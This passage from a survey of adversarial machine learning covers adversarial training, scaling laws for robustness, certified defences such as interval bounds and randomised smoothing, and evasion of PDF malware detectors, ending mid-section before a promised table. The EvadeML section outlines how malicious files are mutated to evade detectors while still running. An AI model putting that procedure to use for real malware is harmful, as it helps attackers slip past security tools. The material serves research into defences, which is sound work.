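According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. *Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returned to training on one-step attacks, which had failed completely in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Its attack starts at a random point in the perturbation set, takes one FGSM step of about 1.25ε and projects the result back into the set. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way for six minutes reached 45% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255.

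The method could still collapse. Within one pass through the data, accuracy under PGD could drop to zero while accuracy under the one-step training attack kept rising, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The network has learned to defeat the training attack, as earlier FGSM-trained networks had. Wong and colleagues periodically ran PGD on a few training images and stopped training when accuracy fell. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that the random start only postpones the collapse, mainly by making the average change to the image smaller. They added a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way at nearby points, so a single step remains a good attack.

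Robust overfitting is slower, and it happens even when the training attack is strong. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained with full PGD. Soon after they first lowered the learning rate, accuracy on attacked test images began to fall, even though accuracy on attacked training images kept improving. Stopping near the peak in test accuracy made plain PGD training about as robust as TRADES and most other improved methods of the time. Part of the published gains may therefore have come from when training stopped rather than from the new loss functions.

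### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found that PGD training on CIFAR-10 could reach nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images but only about 47% on attacked test images. They explained this gap with a simple model in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre, with large noise in each feature. In this model, one example can be enough to learn an accurate linear classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

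The worst-case margin from the first section, y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁, shows why. Every weight estimated from a few examples contains some random error. These errors mostly cancel across thousands of features in the ordinary score, but they add up in ‖w‖₁ because the attacker can exploit each one in whichever direction does harm. Averaging over more examples shrinks these errors.

For robustness, having more images turned out to matter more than having true labels for them. Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled training images and used it to label 500,000 others. They then trained a robust network on both sets with TRADES, whose stability term doesn't use the true label, so the first network's labelling errors do limited damage. RobustBench lists the robust network's accuracy under AutoAttack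 as 59.53%.

Researchers then replaced collected images with generated ones. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step. They reached 70.69% robust accuracy with up to 50 million generated images. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 draws on no new photographs, so the benefit presumably comes from variations that make the training set harder to memorise.

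### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

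where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The loss is the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, and training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. A second fit converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is about a point higher than under AutoAttack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss.

Putting equal values of N and D into the two formulas gives these predictions:

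| Parameters and images, each | Operations | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 10 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 84% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 90% |

Each hundredfold increase in computation yields a smaller gain than the one before. The best generator that Bartoldson and colleagues used produced images not quite as good as real ones. With that generator, the constant rises from 0.48 to 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%.

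According to the law, Wang, Pang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59%. The best network in the study had 366 million parameters and reached 73.71%.

The ceiling is much less certain than these results because it is extrapolated far beyond the networks used to estimate it. Those networks all share one general design, and a better design could change the constants.

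Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether the remaining errors were really errors. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions and were right about 64% of the time, 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Leaving these out raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%.

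The match between the 90% ceiling and the 90% human score is weak evidence of a common limit. The three people tested were members of the research team, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not them. Changes computed to fool human vision might lower the human score further.

People and robust networks also disagree on images that no one has attacked in the usual way. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently chose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. The four networks involved matched an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched it about 86% of the time.

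The average had to be near 50%, because the two networks always disagreed and exactly one of them matched each choice. The result does show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

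### The best scores in 2026

These are the main steps on CIFAR-10, all under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 (0.031, or 7.9/255, for TRADES):

| Year | Network | Additional training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% |
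| 2023 | Wang, Pang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | as above | 93.6% | 75.3% |

According to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), the last network was still the highest entry on RobustBench in July 2026. MeanSparse is an operation added to a finished robust network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their average. Such an operation can also flatten gradients, so the network's lead of 1.6 points should be treated with more caution than the rest of its score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's network first.

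On ImageNet the usual perturbation limit is 4/255. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 47.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the top RobustBench entry in July 2026, a Swin-L network with MeanSparse, had 62.12%. Two papers report higher results that are not on RobustBench. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported 71.0% for ViT-g, a very large network trained on a collection of more than a billion images, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reported 71.54% using generated images. The newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the site's ranking may reflect what people have submitted as much as what is possible.

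### Does robustness cost accuracy?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where the two must conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features, each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

If each of 10,000 weak features averages 0.03 times the label, with noise of size 1, their mean has noise of only 0.01, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the same rule wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so this attack can't reverse it, and a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

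No classifier in this example can have both high ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy. After the attack, an input looks like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A very accurate classifier overrules the strong feature in such cases, so it misclassifies the attacked input. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this example. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy.

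More data can't remove this conflict, because it is a property of the data distribution. Researchers disagree about whether photographs are like the example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Even the closest pairs differed by more than 0.2 in some pixel, several times the usual ε of 0.031. A classifier could therefore label all these images correctly and keep each label the same under every allowed perturbation, if its output changed slowly enough near the data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from training methods that don't find such smooth functions or don't generalise well.

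Bartoldson's invalid images complicate this reply. Some attacked photographs looked to people like another class after changes of at most 8/255, so a wide gap between real photographs doesn't mean that every image between them has a clear label.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) attributes part of the accuracy loss to limited data, since training on altered images can raise ordinary error even when a perfectly accurate and robust predictor exists. Its remedy combines TRADES with unlabelled images and trains the new network to match an ordinarily trained network's predictions on them, both before and after the attack. This helps the new network keep the ordinary network's accuracy.

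In practice the cost has shrunk but not disappeared. Bunzel compared RobustBench networks with ordinary networks of exactly the same design:

| Data and limit | Networks compared | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |

These averages include old networks, which makes the current loss of accuracy look larger. However, about a quarter of the ℓ∞ CIFAR-10 networks on the list had additional training data, which makes the loss look smaller, because the extra data would have helped an ordinary network too. The ViT-g network of 2024, which isn't among those compared, classifies 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. That is slightly more than the median of 82.6% for the ordinary networks in Bunzel's survey, although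 the best of them reaches 91.0%. Scale can therefore make a robust network as accurate as a typical ordinary one, but there is no sign yet that it can make one as accurate as the best.

### Patterns that people don't see

The weak features in Tsipras's example are also a possible explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain many such patterns, which predict the label well but which small changes can reverse. They called them non-robust features and tested the idea as follows:

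1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class, say cat.
2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary network labels it a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the result "cat", and treat every other training image in the same way.
4. Train a new network on these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Nearly all the training labels look wrong to a person, but the new network still classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random. When each class was always given its own fixed wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, accuracy was 43.7%. A network that had learned from the features people see would have scored far below the 10% expected from guessing. The small changes made to the dog images must therefore contain patterns that also occur in images of real cats.

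Critics accept the result but dispute how much it explains. Goh (2019) found that the changes in the random version also leak some robust features, enough for about 24% accuracy, but he found no such leak in the version with fixed wrong labels. Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fooled one network but from which another learned nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples result from defects in a particular network. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks trained without labels, so these features may be useful only to networks trained for classification.

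On the superposition account, by contrast, adversarial examples arise because the concepts a network stores overlap. For example, a two-dimensional layer can hold three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart. Moving the layer's activation one unit towards the second concept then lowers the reading for the first by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference even if the pattern that causes it predicts nothing in the data.

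The two accounts therefore lead to different predictions. If useful but fragile patterns are the main cause, a network without superposition should still be vulnerable when the data contain such patterns. Gorton and Lewis directly changed superposition only in toy models, so their results don't settle the question for real classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also leaves open whether networks use their nonlinear steps to suppress interference or to exploit it.

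### Changes that training did not include

A network trained against one perturbation set often only partly resists others. The ViT-g network has 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks, but only 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which can change a few pixels heavily. Robustness to other attacks depends partly on the network's design. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers, which improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks even more than to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training.

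An attacker who can choose among several norms does more damage than one limited to a single norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that, across ten networks, accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower in the worst case over several norms than under a single norm.

Adversarial training can cover several norms by including them all in the inner maximisation. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, each attack step computes the best move under each of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 and keeps the most damaging one. In 2019 this gave 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could use any of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for the best earlier method. The designer still has to choose the norms in advance.

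Networks are harder to defend against changes that no norm describes well. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested networks on six kinds of black-box change, including geometric masks, altered objects and changes of artistic style. Further training on adversarial examples made ResNet-50 networks more robust to changes in structure but not in colour. A tenfold increase in training data lowered the attacks' success rate by only about 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by about 13.4%.

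## Classifiers with provable robustness, 2018–2026

A stronger attack could still lower the accuracies that even the best networks reach under AutoAttack. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of an attack missing a successful change to an image. PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found no change of up to 0.1 per pixel that made a network misclassify a handwritten 8, but an exhaustive search found one that made the network classify it as a 2.

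A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to an input alters the label the classifier gives it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate. For the same network and set of allowed changes, it cannot exceed accuracy under attack, because a successful attack on a certified input would contradict the proof.

### Bounding the output layer by layer

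Interval bound propagation starts from the range of values that each input feature can take, and computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, a linear step with weights W and constants b produces ranges with

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU unit's output never falls when its input rises, so applying ReLU to both ends of a range gives the new range.

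Take a network with two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3.

The input (0.5, 0.5) has the true label +1 and a score of 0.7. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2.

1. Each feature lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
2. So x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and x₁ − x₂ between −0.4 and 0.4.
3. After the ReLU step, h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4.
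4. The score is at least 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1.

This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove that the label is safe, even though the lowest score an attacker can actually reach is 0.3. The neuron h₁ falls to 0.6 only if x₁ is 0.3, while h₂ rises to 0.4 only if x₁ is 0.7, so the two can't happen together. Interval bounds ignore this because they keep a separate range for each neuron.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, kept more of the connection. Suppose that a neuron's input a lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive. They replace the bent ReLU function with the triangle around it,

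h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ u(a − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

Every real output of the neuron lies in the triangle, so a bound that holds for all points in the triangle also holds for the network. If a neuron's range doesn't include zero, ReLU is linear over that range, so it needs no approximation.

In the example, only h₂ needs a triangle, and its upper edge is 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2. Substituting this for h₂ shows that the score is at least 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5. The minimum of this expression is 0.1, reached when both features are 0.3, so no allowed change to the features can flip the label.

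Finding the lowest score under these constraints is a linear program, but solving one for every image and every wrong class would take too long. Wong and Kolter therefore used duality, as Globerson and Roweis had done for deleted features, and computed a valid lower bound with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. Computing the ranges ℓ and u takes much more computation because it needs a pass for every input feature and for every neuron whose range includes zero.

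### Training on the bound

Such bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about a network trained in the ordinary way. Wong and Kolter could not certify an ordinary network on any of the MNIST test digits at ε = 0.1, although PGD failed to fool it on about 18% of them. They therefore trained a second network to minimise a loss computed from the bounds. Unlike the loss in PGD training, this loss can't understate the damage an attacker can do.

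The new network had a certified accuracy of 94.18% at the same ε. Training took about five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

Gowal and colleagues went back to the looser interval bounds, which need only about two extra passes through the network. For each training image, they form a set of worst-case logits from the lower bound for the true class and the upper bounds for all other classes. The loss is then

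κ · L(ordinary logits, y) + (1 − κ) · L(worst-case logits, y).

During training, κ falls from 1 to ½ and ε rises from 0 to its target, because applying the full bound from the start makes training unstable. For a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for PGD training and two minutes for a faster version of Wong and Kolter's method.

Although looser, interval bounds raised the best certified accuracy of a single network from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Training had produced networks for which interval bounds are nearly exact. On MNIST, they certified 91.79% of the digits on their own, almost as many as a much slower exact solver did. They also take little computation, which let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks.

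### Exact answers and their limits

An input may be safe even if a bound fails to prove it robust. Given enough time, a complete verifier can determine whether it is by splitting the problem into cases. In the two-neuron example, only h₂ needs splitting. The score is 2x₂ − 0.3 when x₁ − x₂ is positive and x₁ + x₂ − 0.3 otherwise. In both cases it is at least 0.3, the true minimum.

| Method | Lower bound on the score | Proves the label safe? |
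|---|---|---|
| intervals | −0.1 | no |
| triangle relaxation | 0.1 | yes |
| splitting into cases | 0.3 | yes |

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 30 of them can produce about a billion. Branch and bound reduces the work by splitting one neuron at a time, computing a quick bound for each case and dropping every case that the bound proves safe. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, included the splits in fast bound propagation on graphics processors, which made the search up to 1,000 times faster than methods that solve linear programs.

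Their technique is part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2021 and again in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks. One used two vision transformers, with only two and three layers, that classified about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The verifiers had 100 seconds per image to check changes of up to 1/255. Another task used an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of its questions allowed changes to only a single pixel. A small perturbation set leaves fewer neurons undecided, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a proof is. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the usual limit for them is 8/255, eight times the limit in the transformer task.

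A proof may also not hold for the program as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks use rounded arithmetic. Earlier competitions accepted attacks that exceeded the input limits by a tiny tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove an input safe while another found an "attack" on it, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules required attacks to obey the input limits exactly, but the verdict can still depend on rounding when the output is very close to the boundary.

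### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates without analysing a network's layers. They start from any classifier f and build a new one, g, that takes a vote over noisy copies of the input:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + η) = c) is largest,

where η adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. Suppose that f gives class A to the noisy copies with probability at least p_A, and gives every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. Then g returns A after any change whose ℓ2 size is below

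R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If only p_A is known, p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof looks for the classifier f that would make g easiest to fool:

1. An attacker's change δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ.
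2. In the example, f may give a wrong label to at most 10% of the noisy copies around x. The damage is greatest if these errors lie where the move raises the probability most.
3. For normal noise, this region is everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = 0.64 from x.
4. With that boundary, the probability of class A after the attack is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. It is 61% for a change of size 0.5 and reaches 50% at 0.64. Any other f that meets the assumption gives A at least this probability.

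Other researchers had already proved guarantees for smoothing, but with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues' radius is the largest possible if nothing more is known about f, because with the flat boundary in step 3, g fails just beyond that radius.

Because the theorem assumes nothing about how f works, it applies to networks of any size. But f has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

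### Samples and confidence

No one can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of the image. They classify 100 copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a lower limit for its probability. If 90,300 of the 100,000 receive class A, p_A is at least about 0.90 with 99.9% confidence, which gives the radius of 0.64. They accept a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate for each image, so up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

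Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 at σ = 0.5. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) presents a method intended to make certification fast enough for small devices, with tests on a Raspberry Pi.

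Labelling an image takes less computation than certifying it. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this even within the certified radius by finding a change that leaves class A only slightly ahead. The ideal classifier g still returns A, but the sampled version will often abstain.

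### Why smoothing suits the ℓ2 norm

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified region is exactly an ℓ2 ball when only the class probabilities are known. To cover every change of up to ε per feature, the ball needs a radius of at least ε√d, where d is the number of features, because those changes form a cube whose corners are that far from the input.

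A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so covering changes of 8/255 to every feature requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about 2.3/255. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 features, the same radius covers changes of a third of one brightness level per feature. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other kinds of noise, which certify regions of other shapes, and negative results about smoothing in general.

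### Removing the noise first

Training a classifier on noisy images lowers its accuracy. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the two networks together form f. But these early denoisers weren't good enough, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 33%, below the 49% Cohen and colleagues had reached.

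Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of many strengths, so the defender only has to select the setting that matches σ. Carlini and colleagues ran the model once on each noisy copy. Running it for many steps, as image generators do, produced sharper pictures but often added details from another class.

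These are the certified accuracies under ℓ2 changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the results in the last column, the classifier was trained further on denoised images for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

| Data | Radius | Smoothing in 2019 | Best other method by 2022 | With diffusion model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
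| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 39.8% | 35.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The diffusion model helped most at small radii. Large radii require strong noise, and even a single denoising step then tends to add content that was not in the original image. Part of the gain also came from better classifiers, trained on far more images than earlier ones. The method is still slow: certifying one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes.

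Later research has tried to reduce the harm from details that denoisers invent. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images that still seem to show the right object. It reports higher certified accuracy than earlier denoising methods at every ℓ2 radius tested. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also addresses the mismatch between denoised images and those the classifier learned from.

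Newer methods aren't always more robust. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.5, higher than every method in its comparison. But Carlini and colleagues had already reached 48.7% and 38.1% at these radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion methods certify more ImageNet images than its own method, which is 9 to 12 times faster.

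### Proofs and attacks at the same radius

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under the best known attack. These two figures can be close for networks trained on bounds. The results below are for ℓ∞ limits, and the attack is PGD.

| Bound used in training | Data | ε | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triangle relaxation | MNIST | 0.1 | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
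| triangle relaxation | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 78.3% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| intervals | MNIST | 0.1 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| intervals | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 1/255 | 16.0% | 9.1% | 6.1% |

The remaining gap between proof and attack can come from loose bounds or from attacks that fail to find adversarial examples that exist. An exact solver can sometimes show which. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, interval bounds certified 44.1% of images for one network and the solver certified 50.0%, so at least 5.9 percentage points of the gap came from loose bounds. For the handwritten 8 at the start of this section, the gap came from the attack, because PGD missed an adversarial example that existed.

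The gap between the best certified networks and the networks that do best under attack is much larger. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, interval training reached 32% certified accuracy in 2018, whereas the leading network in 2026 has about 75% accuracy under AutoAttack. Looser bounds on large networks explain part of the gap, but training on bounds also makes networks less accurate. In the ImageNet experiment, the interval-trained network classified only 16% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 48% for a PGD-trained one. Researchers have also kept using small networks for certified training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer convolutional network, like other recent work.

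For ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, certified accuracy has come much closer to accuracy measured under attack. The CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues trained in 2018 has 66.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the diffusion method has a certified accuracy of 65.5%. Its classifier was trained on additional images, but a version trained without them reached 63.8%.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the perturbation set used in the proof. A certificate with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers an attacker who changes one colour value by half its range, or 1,000 values by about 4 of 255 levels each, but it does not cover larger changes. Wong and Kolter's examples of such changes are small rotations and specially made glasses that fooled a face-recognition system. Certificates for single inputs also do not automatically cover data points that influence each other's labels.

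Designers can prove robustness to other kinds of change, but each kind requires new mathematics. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) certifies networks against attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount, much as FDROP allowed for a few deleted features. Its experiments cover small networks and changes to three to five pixels.

A perturbation set can also be too large. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows changes that make a photograph look like another class. A classifier certified to keep the original label would misclassify the changed photograph despite its proof of robustness.

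A certificate can't show that a classifier's prediction is correct. The true labels are known for a test set, but a deployed classifier can only check whether its prediction stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε. Wong and Kolter suggest using this check to detect attacks. If an attacker changes a correctly classified image by at most ε and gets a different label, the altered image can't have a certificate, because the original lies within ε of it and has another label. Rejecting every input without a certificate therefore catches all such attacks, but it also rejects harmless inputs that lie near a decision boundary or for which the bound is too loose.

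## Attacks on real files and objects, and on linked data points, 2013–2026

Most of the attacks and proofs so far treat an input as a list of numbers that the attacker can edit directly. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack on PDF detectors, for example, raised keyword counts in feature vectors without producing any PDF files. Direct editing is nearly possible with a digital image, but a malware author has to produce a file that still works, and the detector then computes the numbers from that file. Researchers call the set of possible files the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space.

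### Malicious PDF files that still work

A PDF file is a tree-like structure of objects, such as pages, fonts and scripts, that refer to each other. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, an online service that scored how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that used 202 features, 135 of them publicly documented. It computed these features by searching the file's raw bytes for text patterns, so the attackers could insert dummy content that PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. This let them change 68 features, about half of which they could increase but not decrease.

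Changing one feature can change others. For example, lengthening the author's name also makes the file larger, which shifts the relative positions of other items in it. Šrndić and Laskov therefore computed the complete target feature vector first, then wrote the file in a single step. One of their attacks copied the features of a benign file, and another ran Biggio's gradient method on a substitute SVM.

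They tested 100 malicious files that PDFrate had seen in training, nearly all of which it scored at 100%. An attacker who knew only the features could lower the median score to about 33%. An attacker who also knew the training data and the type of classifier could lower it only to about 28%.

PDFrate's designers had proposed defending it by also training it on malicious files altered by the expected attack. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against that attack, but when the attacker did something else, accuracy on the attacked files fell below 10%.

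Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, automated the search for working evasions. They attacked a copy of PDFrate and the nonlinear SVM that had seemed almost impossible to evade in 2013. Their method, later known as EvadeML, evolves a malicious file as follows:

1. Make 48 variants of the file by randomly deleting, inserting and replacing objects, with the new objects taken from benign files.
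2. Open each variant in a virtual machine and check that it still contacts the same internet addresses as the original.
3. Ask the detector for each variant's score.
4. Replace the variants that no longer work, keep the most benign-looking of the rest, and change them again, for up to 20 generations.

The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's parameters. EvadeML found working evasions of both detectors for all 500 malicious files tested. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for the SVM.

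Both detectors relied on features that had little to do with the malicious behaviour. For instance, malware authors rarely include text, so PDFrate had learned to treat a file without fonts as suspicious. Inserting ordinary pages into one malicious file raised its font count from 0 to 70 and changed many other features. Its score fell from 0.998 to 0.43, and the malicious code still ran.

The search needs a score for every variant, so Xu, Qi and Evans thought that hiding the scores might make it infeasible. But *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reports a method that works with more limited feedback and achieves a 100% evasion rate against both detectors.

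### Training on vectors and training on files

Training a defence on altered feature vectors may prepare it for the wrong attacks if attackers have to produce working files. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, measured how much this matters for four PDF detectors, all nonlinear SVMs. Two of them, SL2013 and its successor Hidost, check which paths are present in the file's tree of objects. SL2013 is the SVM that Xu, Qi and Evans attacked, though they called it Hidost. The other two detectors use PDFrate's 135 public features, one with their numerical values and the other only with whether each value is zero.

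Tong and colleagues hardened each detector with Li and Vorobeychik's retraining loop, which repeatedly attacks the detector and adds the evasions to its training data. This approximates robust optimisation, and it was the only general method that they could apply to all four detectors. They compared two attackers. The first edits vectors. Starting from a malicious vector x_M, it looks for a vector x that minimises

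f(x) + λ‖x − x_M‖²,

where f is the detector's score and λ sets the penalty for changes. When the features are binary, the squared distance is the number of changed features. The second attacker is EvadeML, which edits real files.

They then ran EvadeML against every hardened detector, starting from 100 malicious files that they had not used for retraining. The table gives the share of files for which EvadeML failed. The last column is for a modified version of the vector attack, explained below.

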